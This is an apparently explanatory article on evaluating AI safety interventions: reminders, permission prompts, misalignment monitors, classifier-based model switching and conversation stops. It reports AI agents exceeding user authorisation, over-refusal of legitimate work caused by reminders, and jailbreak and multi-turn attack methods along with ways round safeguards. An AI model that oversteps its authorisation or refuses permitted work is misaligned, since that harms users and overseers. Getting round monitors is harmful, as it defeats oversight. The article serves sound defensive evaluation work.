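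From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow, and it limits the reports to those items. The reports therefore won't show whether the users were better off or whether break notices had any effect. A better test would randomly assign adult users to receive break notices at different intervals or not at all, and measure their time online and their distress some weeks later.

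Alerting a parent is a much stronger step than notifying the user. Suppose 0.15% of minors show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT users in general, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The share of correct alerts is then

$$\frac{0.0015 \times 0.9}{0.0015 \times 0.9 + 0.9985 \times 0.01} \approx 12\%.$$

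A low figure may still be acceptable when a missed case could lead to a death. But a false alert exposes a private conversation, which the operator can't undo, and it could endanger a child with an abusive parent. The message should therefore describe possible signs and suggest how to talk about them, without presenting the monitor's uncertain result as fact. A trained reviewer could first remove many false alarms, but this would cause some delay.

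### Asking a person to approve

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 put the figure at 97%. Like clinicians' override rates, this is weak evidence of alert fatigue by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also have more reason to disagree with a plan than with a single command.

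Anthropic's experiment is more informative. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then compared each tester's answer with an automatic classifier's decision on the same command. Its published totals imply the following split.

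| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This comes closer to measuring alert fatigue than most of the hospital studies do, because it counts wrong decisions, not just approvals. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, or they may have been tired.

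The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so the experiment probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own files. Anthropic published it to support a change in its product. Still, the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands early in a session, so the prompts would not look like good protection even if that result were greatly exaggerated.

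Frequent prompts can also lead people to switch off the protection. Among Claude Code users, 62% had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, which replaces most permission prompts. The agent can read and search files without a check because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, since users can review those edits through version control. A classifier checks all other actions before they run. According to Anthropic, a fast first filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check reduces this to 0.4%.

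At that low rate, the two checks together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

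Human review is most useful when the person knows something the software can't find out, such as which of two similar jobs they meant to cancel. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The travel company could likewise ask customers to confirm the cancellation of a non-refundable flight, but not every search or change of seat. The prompt should name the flight and the amount the customer would lose, since a generic "Allow this action?" gives them nothing to check.

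### Switching to another model

Some requests are dangerous mainly because a very capable model would answer them well. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

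That is a trigger rate, so it includes both real risks and false alarms. Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but trigger the classifiers anyway. Accepting these is defensible for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where $B$ is enormous and a false alarm usually just gives the user a somewhat weaker answer.

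Anthropic has since widened the margin for cybersecurity and narrowed it for biology. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but flagged ordinary programming more often. In August it narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches in testing. On the current model, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

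The average rate of switching to a fallback model doesn't show how much the rate varies between tasks. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that every task in ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, triggered the fallback. A user whose job consists of similar tasks would rarely get the model they chose.

A single switch to a weaker model can also affect later answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and that the classifier may fire again if the flagged request is still in the history. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

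Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar system in which users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, the software pauses the conversation when a message is flagged and lets the user edit the message or choose another model. Companies that use the API have to set up switching themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users. The restriction affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. After criticism, the company apologised, made the safeguard visible and warned that false alarms might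 increase.

This episode counts against Fitzgerald's proposal to make safety measures invisible, because users also objected to a hidden one. A reasonable rule is to tell users whenever an intervention may have made their answer worse. Otherwise they can't judge the answer properly, report a mistake or look for help elsewhere. Users don't need to be told about a reminder the model correctly ignores, because it changes nothing for them.

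### Stopping an action or a conversation

Stopping a conversation works even when the model would ignore a reminder, but only if the stop comes in time. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, so it may not stop the conversation until after the agent has deleted a file.

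What happens after a flag depends on how the developer's software connects to the model.

| Connection | Alert to the developer | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that lets OpenAI follow the conversation | Yes, if set up | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes, if set up | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The features that allow a stop are saved reasoning, a continuous connection (WebSocket), and OpenAI's own compaction. A developer who uses none of them could wrongly assume that setting up alerts also turns on stops. The alert contains only an identifier, which the developer's software uses to look up a category of concern. The category may be missing, for example when a customer has asked OpenAI not to retain its data.

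OpenAI says that a flag is a reason to review the agent's work and does not prove that anything went wrong. When a conversation is stopped, the developer's software should send no further actions, avoid retrying automatically, keep the records, and show the available details to the person responsible, who then has to check what the agent already changed. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation through the API, so a false alarm can make the user lose a long task.

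The rules are gentler in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that after a pause, users can often read the monitor's findings, compare them with what they wanted, and let the agent continue. The monitor stays on and can pause the chat again. On mobile, OpenAI may end the chat without a detailed explanation or a way to resume. Pausing with a stated reason is usually better than ending the chat because the user can correct a false alarm, but it works only while pauses are rare enough for people to read the findings.

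Auto mode avoids both problems by blocking one action before it runs. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

The benefit of letting the agent continue is large in long sessions. Suppose the classifier checks 200 harmless actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, independently of one another. If each false alarm ended the session,

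$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 55\%$$

of such sessions would fail. When the agent can try another way, the same error rate produces less than one wasted attempt per session on average.

Some actions should stay blocked whatever the agent or user says. Auto mode's classifier never approves sending secrets outside the user's systems, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The travel company can be equally strict with Dana Price's room number, with less risk of error. Its database records who made each booking, so ordinary software can withhold another customer's details before they reach the model, without relying on a classifier to infer intent.

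## Measuring the safety benefit

A reminder's safety benefit is the reduction in harmful replies it causes. The most direct way to measure this is to copy a conversation at the point where the reminder would fire, continue some copies with it and others without it, and compare how often the replies are harmful. Published results vary widely. One simple reminder hardly helped the least safe models in one test, and in another it prevented many attacks but spoiled about as many answers to harmless requests.

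### Replaying a conversation

Suppose the travel company has 300 test conversations in which a customer asks for someone else's booking details. Its software restores each conversation to the point where the trigger would fire and continues it in three ways: with the reminder, with nothing added, and with neutral text of the same length, such as a note on how the company writes dates. The model, its settings and the position of the added message stay the same. A judge then decides whether each reply is harmful, without knowing which version produced it.

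Let $h_R$, $h_0$ and $h_N$ be the shares of harmful replies with the reminder, with nothing added and with neutral text. Then

$$h_0 - h_R = (h_0 - h_N) + (h_N - h_R).$$

The safety benefit, $h_0 - h_R$, is the effect of adding any text at all, $h_0 - h_N$, plus the effect of the reminder's content, $h_N - h_R$. If the shares are 60% with nothing added, 55% with neutral text and 20% with the reminder, the benefit is 40 percentage points, of which 35 come from the content.

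The hospital trial in *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations* used a similar design. Its software generated reminders for all 6,480 patients but showed them to doctors for only half. A developer can make a closer comparison by running the same conversation with and without the reminder.

The reply without the reminder has to be newly generated, not taken from the recorded conversation. If the company chose these conversations because the model had leaked a booking, some of the leaks happened by chance, and a second attempt would often be safe even without the reminder. Using the recorded replies would therefore overstate the reminder's benefit. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) avoided this mistake in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They had a language model play users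 with psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and looked for the first reply that a judge rated at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. To test whether the user's message had provoked that reply, they generated new replies to both the original message and a calmer rewrite.

With one reply per version, the informative conversations are those in which only one version is harmful. Suppose that 140 of the 300 are harmful only without the reminder and 20 only with it. The benefit is $(140 - 20)/300 = 40\%$, with a standard error of

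$$\frac{\sqrt{140 + 20 - (140-20)^2/300}}{300} \approx 3.5\%,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33 to 47 percentage points. Some of the 20 will be chance, but the company should read them all and run them again, because a reminder can backfire.

### What neutral text rules out

Even meaningless text can change how safely a model behaves. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. A reminder is thousands of times shorter, so its length should matter much less, but these results suggest that the direction of any effect is hard to predict.

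GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%. A model that completes fewer harmful tasks may therefore have become less competent rather than more careful.

Small changes to a conversation can also affect safety. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) took conversations in which a model had behaved unsafely, deleted some of the user's words and replayed them. Deleting the words that its method identified as the cause of the failure made 56% or 70% of the conversations safe, depending on the judge, but deleting the same number of words at random made about 27% safe. Without that control, the method would have looked much more precise than it was. In Ding and colleagues' tests, placebo exchanges likewise produced part of the improvement seen with the reminder.

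Neutral text can differ from a reminder in tone as well as content, so a second control is useful. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) compared automatic repair prompts for small programming models with an empty prompt of the same structure and a realistic prompt about an error from a different problem. The travel company could add a realistic reminder about baggage limits. If this also reduced leaks, any official-sounding instruction might make the model more careful. Controls need testing too, since the pilot version of the empty prompt in that study had a defect that destroyed the task.

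### Judging the replies

A judge who can see the reminder may expect a safer reply and score it accordingly, so the software should remove the reminder from the transcript. The judge still needs the rest of the conversation, because the same reply can be safe or dangerous depending on an earlier fact. In one case from *DailySafe* (2026), telling the user to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance is harmful if the vehicle is 2.26 metres high but not if it is 2.00 metres high. Some replies mention the reminder and so reveal that the model received one, so the company should also check whether the result holds when those replies are excluded.

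Most researchers use a language model as the judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between scores from two judge models made by different companies, and rewording the judge's instructions made little difference. For single exchanges, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with those of individual doctors, compared with 0.41 between pairs of doctors. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one doctor, but neither was very reliable. If the judge doesn't know which version it is scoring, such errors should affect all versions alike and mostly make a real difference harder to detect.

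In another of their checks, judge models scored replies more leniently when the same model had written them, so it is better to use a different model as the judge. When software can recognise the harm, such as Dana Price's room number appearing in the reply, it is better still to check for it directly with software.

### Why later turns count

A test that scores only the next reply can make a reminder look better than it is. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, targeted deletions made 84% of final replies safe, but the figure was 56% or 70% on a stricter measure that covered the rest of the conversation.

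The benefit may also fade between reminders. When the software repeated the full persona every eight turns in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the student's scores differed from the control group's in the four turns after each repeat, but not detectably in the next four. A researcher who scored only those first four turns would have overestimated how much the repeats slowed the drift.

Improving one reply can make later ones safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a chatbot's first concerning reply with a safer one and continued both versions of the conversation for five more exchanges. Later replies in the rewritten version were about 0.4 points less concerning on a ten-point scale, and this difference did not detectably shrink. The effect is small, and a reminder would probably achieve less on average because the model might ignore it.

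Scoring later turns also requires new user messages, since the recorded ones respond to the old reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues had the simulated user write new messages in each version. This matters for the travel company because a refused customer may try again, perhaps by claiming to be Dana Price's assistant. The company could continue each version for five turns and count the version as harmful if any reply reveals the booking.

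### Firing, heeding and preventing harm

A developer should report three measures separately: how often the trigger fired in risky conversations, how often the model followed the reminder, and how much harm decreased. They should be separate because good results on one don't guarantee good results on the others.

Take 1,000 risky conversations, 600 of which would lead to a harmful reply without a reminder.

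| Risky conversations that get a reminder | Harmful replies after a reminder | Total harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 600 |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 500 | 20% | 400 |
| 900 | 20% | 240 |

A perfect trigger with a weak reminder leaves 500 harmful replies, more than one that misses half the risks but sends a strong reminder. DART had this problem on MT-AgentRisk, where it flagged every attack, but a quarter of them still succeeded.

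An agent may follow a reminder too late to prevent harm. The travel assistant might refuse to discuss Dana Price's booking after emailing the itinerary to the customer. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had started the harmful task.

The same gap appears in medicine. Alagiakrishnan, Ballermann and colleagues (2019), in *Utilization of computerized clinical decision support for potentially inappropriate medications*, studied 8,222 alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients. Doctors responded to 37.1% of the alerts at a geriatric clinic and 13.4% at a family practice, but stopped the drug after only 1.0% and 1.3% of alerts, respectively. The geriatric specialists may have advised patients' own doctors to stop some drugs, which would not show up in the records. Even when an alert changes what doctors order, patients may not benefit,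 as the kidney-injury trial showed.

Harm can also fall simply because a model refuses more often. *DailySafe* offers a way to check for this, using 60 pairs of conversations that differ in one earlier user message, which either keeps or removes the risk. GPT-6 Sol went ahead with the final request in 17.2% of trials when the risk was present and 85.0% when it was not, so most of its caution depended on the risk. Those tests did not involve reminders, but a developer could test a reminder on similar pairs. If the reminder lowers both rates by a similar amount, it has made the model more reluctant without improving its judgement.

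### Number needed to remind

The number needed to remind is the number of reminders sent for each harmful reply prevented. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor flagged 900 risky conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, for a total of 10,890. If each gets one reminder, and the reminder cuts harmful replies in the risky ones by 40 percentage points, it prevents $900 \times 0.40 = 360$. The number needed to remind is

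$$\frac{10{,}890}{360} \approx 30.$$

More generally, the number of reminders needed to prevent one harmful reply is $1/(p \times d)$, where $p$ is the trigger's positive predictive value and $d$ is the fall in the share of harmful replies among risky cases. The confidence interval of 33 to 47 points for $d$ gives a range of about 26 to 37 reminders. Better targeting would lower this number most. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to about 5, whereas a reminder that prevented every harmful reply would reduce it only to about 20, assuming that 60% of the risky conversations would otherwise have led to a harmful reply.

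A low number of reminders per harmful reply prevented can be misleading by itself. If the trigger fired on only 100 conversations, 90 of them risky, the same reminder would prevent 36 harmful replies, with fewer than three reminders for each, but 564 of the original 600 would remain. The developer should therefore always report the remaining harm alongside this number.

The term "number needed to remind" is also used in medicine, with a different meaning. According to Patient Safety Solutions, Einbinder and colleagues defined it in 2014 as the number of patients a reminder reaches for each recommended action that follows. Alagiakrishnan and colleagues used a similar measure that counts alerts instead of patients, and found 5.8 alerts per response of any kind and about 82 per drug stopped. Both figures count responses that doctors might have made anyway, so neither shows how many alerts it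 took to change a decision.

The measure here is closer to the number needed to treat, which is the number of patients doctors must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Mendes, Alves and Batel-Marques (2017), in *Number needed to treat (NNT) in clinical literature*, describe it as a measure of absolute effect, so it depends on how common the outcome is without treatment. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* applies the same idea to alerts. Its "number needed to benefit" is the number of alerts per good outcome beyond usual care. Because it assumes that every alert leads to action, it gives a best case, like the figure of 20 for a reminder that always works.

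Published estimates for drug alerts are higher. AHRQ PSNet (2016), a US government website on patient safety, summarises an analysis of more than 270,000 prescriptions in which preventing one adverse drug event took more than 300 alerts. Another summary on the site gives more than 123 unnecessary alerts per event prevented for opioids in an emergency department. These numbers don't show that reminders for models are more efficient, because an adverse drug event injures a patient, while many harmful replies injure nobody.

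### When harmful replies are rare

A test with no failures does not show that failures never happen. If the true rate of harmful replies is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies could still be about 1%. At that rate, a service with 100,000 such conversations a year would produce about 1,000 harmful replies. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a harmful reply.

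The trials also have to be independent. If the company runs ten conversations 30 times each, it has 300 replies but only ten situations. Even if none of the replies fail, up to 26% of similar situations could still be prone to failure.

Showing a benefit is harder still. If no replies are harmful either with or without the reminder, the test can't show that the reminder did anything. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful replies from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,700 conversations for each version, though pairing may reduce this somewhat. The judge's errors are also a serious problem at these rates. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful would flag about three in 300 by mistake, so a person should read every reply it flags.

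Developers can test on conversations that often go wrong, but the benefit measured there won't apply directly to ordinary traffic. If only 2% of the 900 risky conversations would lead to a harmful reply, instead of 60%, a reminder that still prevents two-thirds of those replies would prevent 12, and the number needed to remind would rise from 30 to about 900. Developers therefore need to estimate how often harm occurs in real use as well as test on difficult cases.

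### The self-reminder, from 2023 to 2026

Xie, Yi, Shao and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the earliest safety reminders in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The self-reminder surrounds the user's request with a general appeal to be responsible. The version used in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* ends with an instruction to act responsibly and avoid producing anything harmful or misleading.

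*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023) reports that the method did fairly well on early versions of ChatGPT. The two 2026 retests also measured its effect on harmless requests.

| Test | Harm without → with the reminder | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 version, jailbreaks | 66.4% → 28.1% | – |
| ChatGPT, 2024 version, jailbreaks | 52.1% → 20.2% | – |
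| 17 models controlling a robotic health attendant | 90.1% → 84.6% | No significant change in refusals overall, but 7.0% → 96.3% for one model |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multi-turn attacks | 74.9% → 44.0% | Full compliance 93.0% → 61.1% |

In the robot study, the researchers applied the reminder only to the 17 of 72 models that had violated medical ethics in more than 80% of harmful tasks. The violation rate fell in 15 of them, but by at most 13 percentage points, and every model remained above 70%. The researchers suggest that a reminder relies on safety training the model already has, so weakly trained models gain little. That seems plausible, so the small average benefit may not apply to safer models.

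The lowest violation rate on the harmful instructions for any model in the test was 71.9%, so medgemma-4b-it had at least that rate even though it was the one model that began refusing almost all harmless requests. The reminder therefore made the model nearly useless and still unsafe, unless the judge counted some of its refusals as violations.

*TRACE* tested a reminder placed around every user message against seven automated attack methods, which pursued 120 harmful goals over several turns. The reminder worked best against Crescendo, which escalates gradually, reducing its success rate from 74.2% to 25.8%. It was much less effective against X-Teaming, in which several models plan the attack together, reducing its success rate from 90.8% to 71.7%. With the reminder, attackers needed 1.7 to 4.1 times as much effort per successful attack, depending on the method.

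However, the reminder reduced full compliance with harmless requests by 32 percentage points, about as much as it reduced average attack success (31 points). The harmless requests were on sensitive subjects, so compliance with ordinary requests would probably fall less. The loss wasn't inevitable on such a small model, since the version that the researchers trained to weigh both innocent and hostile interpretations had an attack success rate of 14.5% and fully answered 93.3% of the harmless requests.

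Neither retest included neutral text, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the reminder's content. They also provide little evidence about the strongest current models, because one used models chosen because they were the least safe and the other used a small model from 2024.

### OpenAI's gains without baselines

When OpenAI introduced its safety summaries in May 2026, it reported that safe responses in long single conversations increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. In its tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

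The summaries probably explain little of the improvement within single conversations, because they are meant to carry facts from one conversation to another. OpenAI also updated its policies and trained the model to use context more carefully, and its results do not separate the effects of these changes. Replaying the same conversations through the newly trained model, with and without the summary, would isolate the summary's effect.

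OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the changes or the number of test conversations. A 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15%, which would add 5 safe responses per 100 conversations and leave 85 failures, or from 60% to 90%, which would add 30 and leave 10. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the gain would be 50 per 100. A developer therefore can't calculate a number needed to remind from the published figures.

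If the rate of safe responses rose by half, it can't have started above 67%, and if it rose by 50 percentage points, it can't have started above 50%. Either way, ChatGPT failed to give the intended safe response in at least a third of the long self-harm conversations before the changes. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably lower.

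## Measuring the capability cost

A reminder's capability cost is how much it lowers quality, task success or speed, or raises expense, on harmless work. In one set of tests, the same reminder lowered one model's score on grade-school maths problems by one percentage point and another's by 33. Developers therefore need to measure the loss on their own model and tasks. They also need more test tasks than many published studies use, because small tests can easily miss a loss of two or three points.

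### Four kinds of cost

Over-refusal is the easiest cost to notice. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tests for it with 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of them overall, with individual rates from 6.6% to 19.5%. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures over-refusal in models that take audio, and reports that the system prompt affects the rate.

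Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated on six production models in August. That makes them poor at ranking models, but they can still expose a bad reminder, since a refusal rate near zero has plenty of room to rise. The developer must count refusals directly, because a safety classifier labels the refusal of a harmless question "safe" and so misses the problem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026).

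A model can also accept a task but do it worse, for example by booking a connection that is too short. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests task success by giving agents professional work in real business software. In one of its tasks, the same model earned 19 of 28 points on one run and none on another, so one run per task is not enough to measure success.

Third, reminders can worsen a model's style and reduce users' trust. A reply can be correct and still lecture the user or treat them as a suspect. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale for a model judge, which runs from a direct answer through hedging and plain refusal to a reply that moralises or ends the conversation. The scale catches diluted answers that a count of refusals would miss. But it can't measure trust, which requires asking users or observing whether they come back.

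The last thing to measure is added tokens and delay. The reminder's own text is usually short, but the model may also write more or take extra steps because of it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this overhead for 11 defences on small open models. The self-reminder added few output tokens. SmoothLLM, which answers several altered copies of each request, increased delay and energy use by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B.

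### Cost per reminder and cost over all traffic

If a share $r$ of harmless conversations gets a reminder, and the reminder costs $c$ on average in each of those, the average cost over all harmless traffic is

$$r \times c.$$

Suppose a strong reminder lowers task success by 3 percentage points wherever it appears, and a mild one by 0.3 points. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones. Sending the strong reminder to those 9,990 conversations would make about 300 more tasks fail, while sending the mild one to all 999,000 would make about 3,000 more fail.

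The average loss over all traffic, $r \times c$, can look small even when $c$, the loss in conversations that get a reminder, is large. On one benchmark, DART sent a reminder in 12% of harmless conversations and raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points, so roughly two in three of those reminders caused a refusal. The same users, such as the toxicologist, may also get most of the false alarms. Developers should report $c$ as well as $r \times c$, because the average doesn't show how much the reminder affects the people who get it.

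### How added instructions affect performance

Adding an instruction can make a model fail a problem it had solved, even if its original answer already followed that instruction. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models problems in maths, question answering and programming, and kept the problems that each model solved for its own retest. They then gave each model those problems again with five added instructions, based on features of its own correct answer such as the length or a word it contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of its problems the second time, and the other models solved between 64.1% and 88.5%.

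These figures probably overstate the harm. Qi and colleagues kept only problems that the model had already solved, so a second attempt could not improve the score. They also reworded some of the maths problems to be as long as the versions with extra instructions, without adding any requirements. On average, six models solved 94.6% of the reworded problems and 89.4% of those with extra instructions. About half of the loss therefore appeared without any new instruction, although Qi and colleagues call the effect of rewording negligible.

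When Qi and colleagues required models to include one to 16 keywords in their answers to maths problems, success fell fastest over the first five keywords and then levelled off. The models included the keywords over 94% of the time, so a test of instruction-following alone would have missed the failures in maths.

Models also fail to follow every instruction when given many more of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, and by 80 rules no model produced an essay that followed every one. This is a harsh standard, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all 80 in $0.95^{80} \approx 1.7\%$ of essays.

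Conflicts between instructions seem to explain much of the decline. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) traces it to particular pairs of conflicting instructions, and reports that rewriting the prompt recovered 11 percentage points for the weakest model but did little for strong ones. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) also found that conflict was an important factor in tests with up to ten instructions. A developer should therefore compare a new reminder with the existing system prompt. If the travel assistant's prompt says to answer every question about a booking in full, the privacy reminder contradicts it, and the model may respond badly even to a customer asking about their own trip.

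Most of these instructions concerned wording and format. Safety instructions have had mixed effects on harmless work. *LPS-Bench* (2026) added descriptions of common attacks to the system prompts of four open models and gave them 56 harmless agent tasks. The change in task success ranged from a loss of 8.9 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B to a gain of 3.6 for Qwen3-32B. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that telling agents they may quit a risky task made them much safer with little loss of helpfulness. The loss may be small because the instruction applies only when there is a risk.

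The self-reminder's effect was much less predictable in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The table shows the accuracy of three small models without and with the reminder.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 81% → 48% | 55% → 54% | 80% → 75% |
| Harder maths (MMLU-Pro) | 48% → 21% | 26% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| Health (MMLU-Pro) | 53% → 15% | 42% → 37% | 49% → 48% |
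| Law (MMLU-Pro) | 31% → 9% | 24% → 21% | 31% → 32% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75% → 76% | 51% → 51% | 54% → 56% |

Llama's scores in health and law are close to what guessing would produce on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. A one-paragraph reminder is unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge. LlamaGuard, a filter that only checks finished answers, produced the same two scores, so the model may have refused to answer, or the scoring software may have failed to read its answers. Reading the failed replies would show which happened. A developer who ran only the instruction-following test would have concluded that the reminder did not reduce capability.

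### The line that passed weeks of testing

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a line in Claude Code's system prompt to curb the model's tendency to write at length. In that line, Anthropic told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss on the evaluations the company ran, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

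Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, but most of the problems had other causes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because the changes affected different users at different times, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations also did not reproduce the problems at first.

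During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April, four days after releasing it. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

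The line was a brevity instruction, so the size of the loss does not carry over to safety reminders. But the case shows that a short, reasonable instruction can harm work it does not mention, and that even long testing will miss the harm if it leaves out the affected tasks. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so the limit may have cut out useful thinking. A safety reminder to keep answers short or avoid detail could do the same.

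The 3% figure is uncertain, because Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or runs, or say whether it is in percentage points. Anyone who checks many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. Both models' scores dropped, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the models are closely related and took the same test. Withdrawing the line was still sensible, because its only benefit was shorter replies. Removing a safety reminder would be a harder decision, because it could also allow more harm.

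Removing one line at a time can also miss a harmful line. If two lines each cause the same damage, removing either one leaves the other in place, and the score does not change. A developer can check for this by adding the reminder alone to a minimal prompt.

The damage to trust may last longer than the fault. When Fortune reported on the hidden limits in Fable 5 in June, it reminded readers of the earlier complaints about Claude Code.

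### Choosing harmless cases

A developer needs harmless cases from ordinary traffic to estimate what most users lose to the reminder, and harmless cases that resemble risky ones to find where it causes mistakes. For the travel assistant, the best case of the second kind uses the same words as the risky question. A customer asks which hotel Dana Price is staying at, but this customer organised the group trip and made Dana's booking, so the assistant should answer.

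A reminder can affect ordinary questions very differently from harmless ones that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested the self-reminder on both, using real users' questions from the Open Assistant dataset and dangerous-sounding ones from XSTest. Averaged over five models, the self-reminder barely changed the rate of full refusals on ordinary questions (1.9% without it, 1.8% with it) but raised it from 4.2% to 5.5% on the dangerous-sounding ones. On the latter, the rate rose from 4.8% to 11.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 8.0% to 2.4% for Qwen2-7B.

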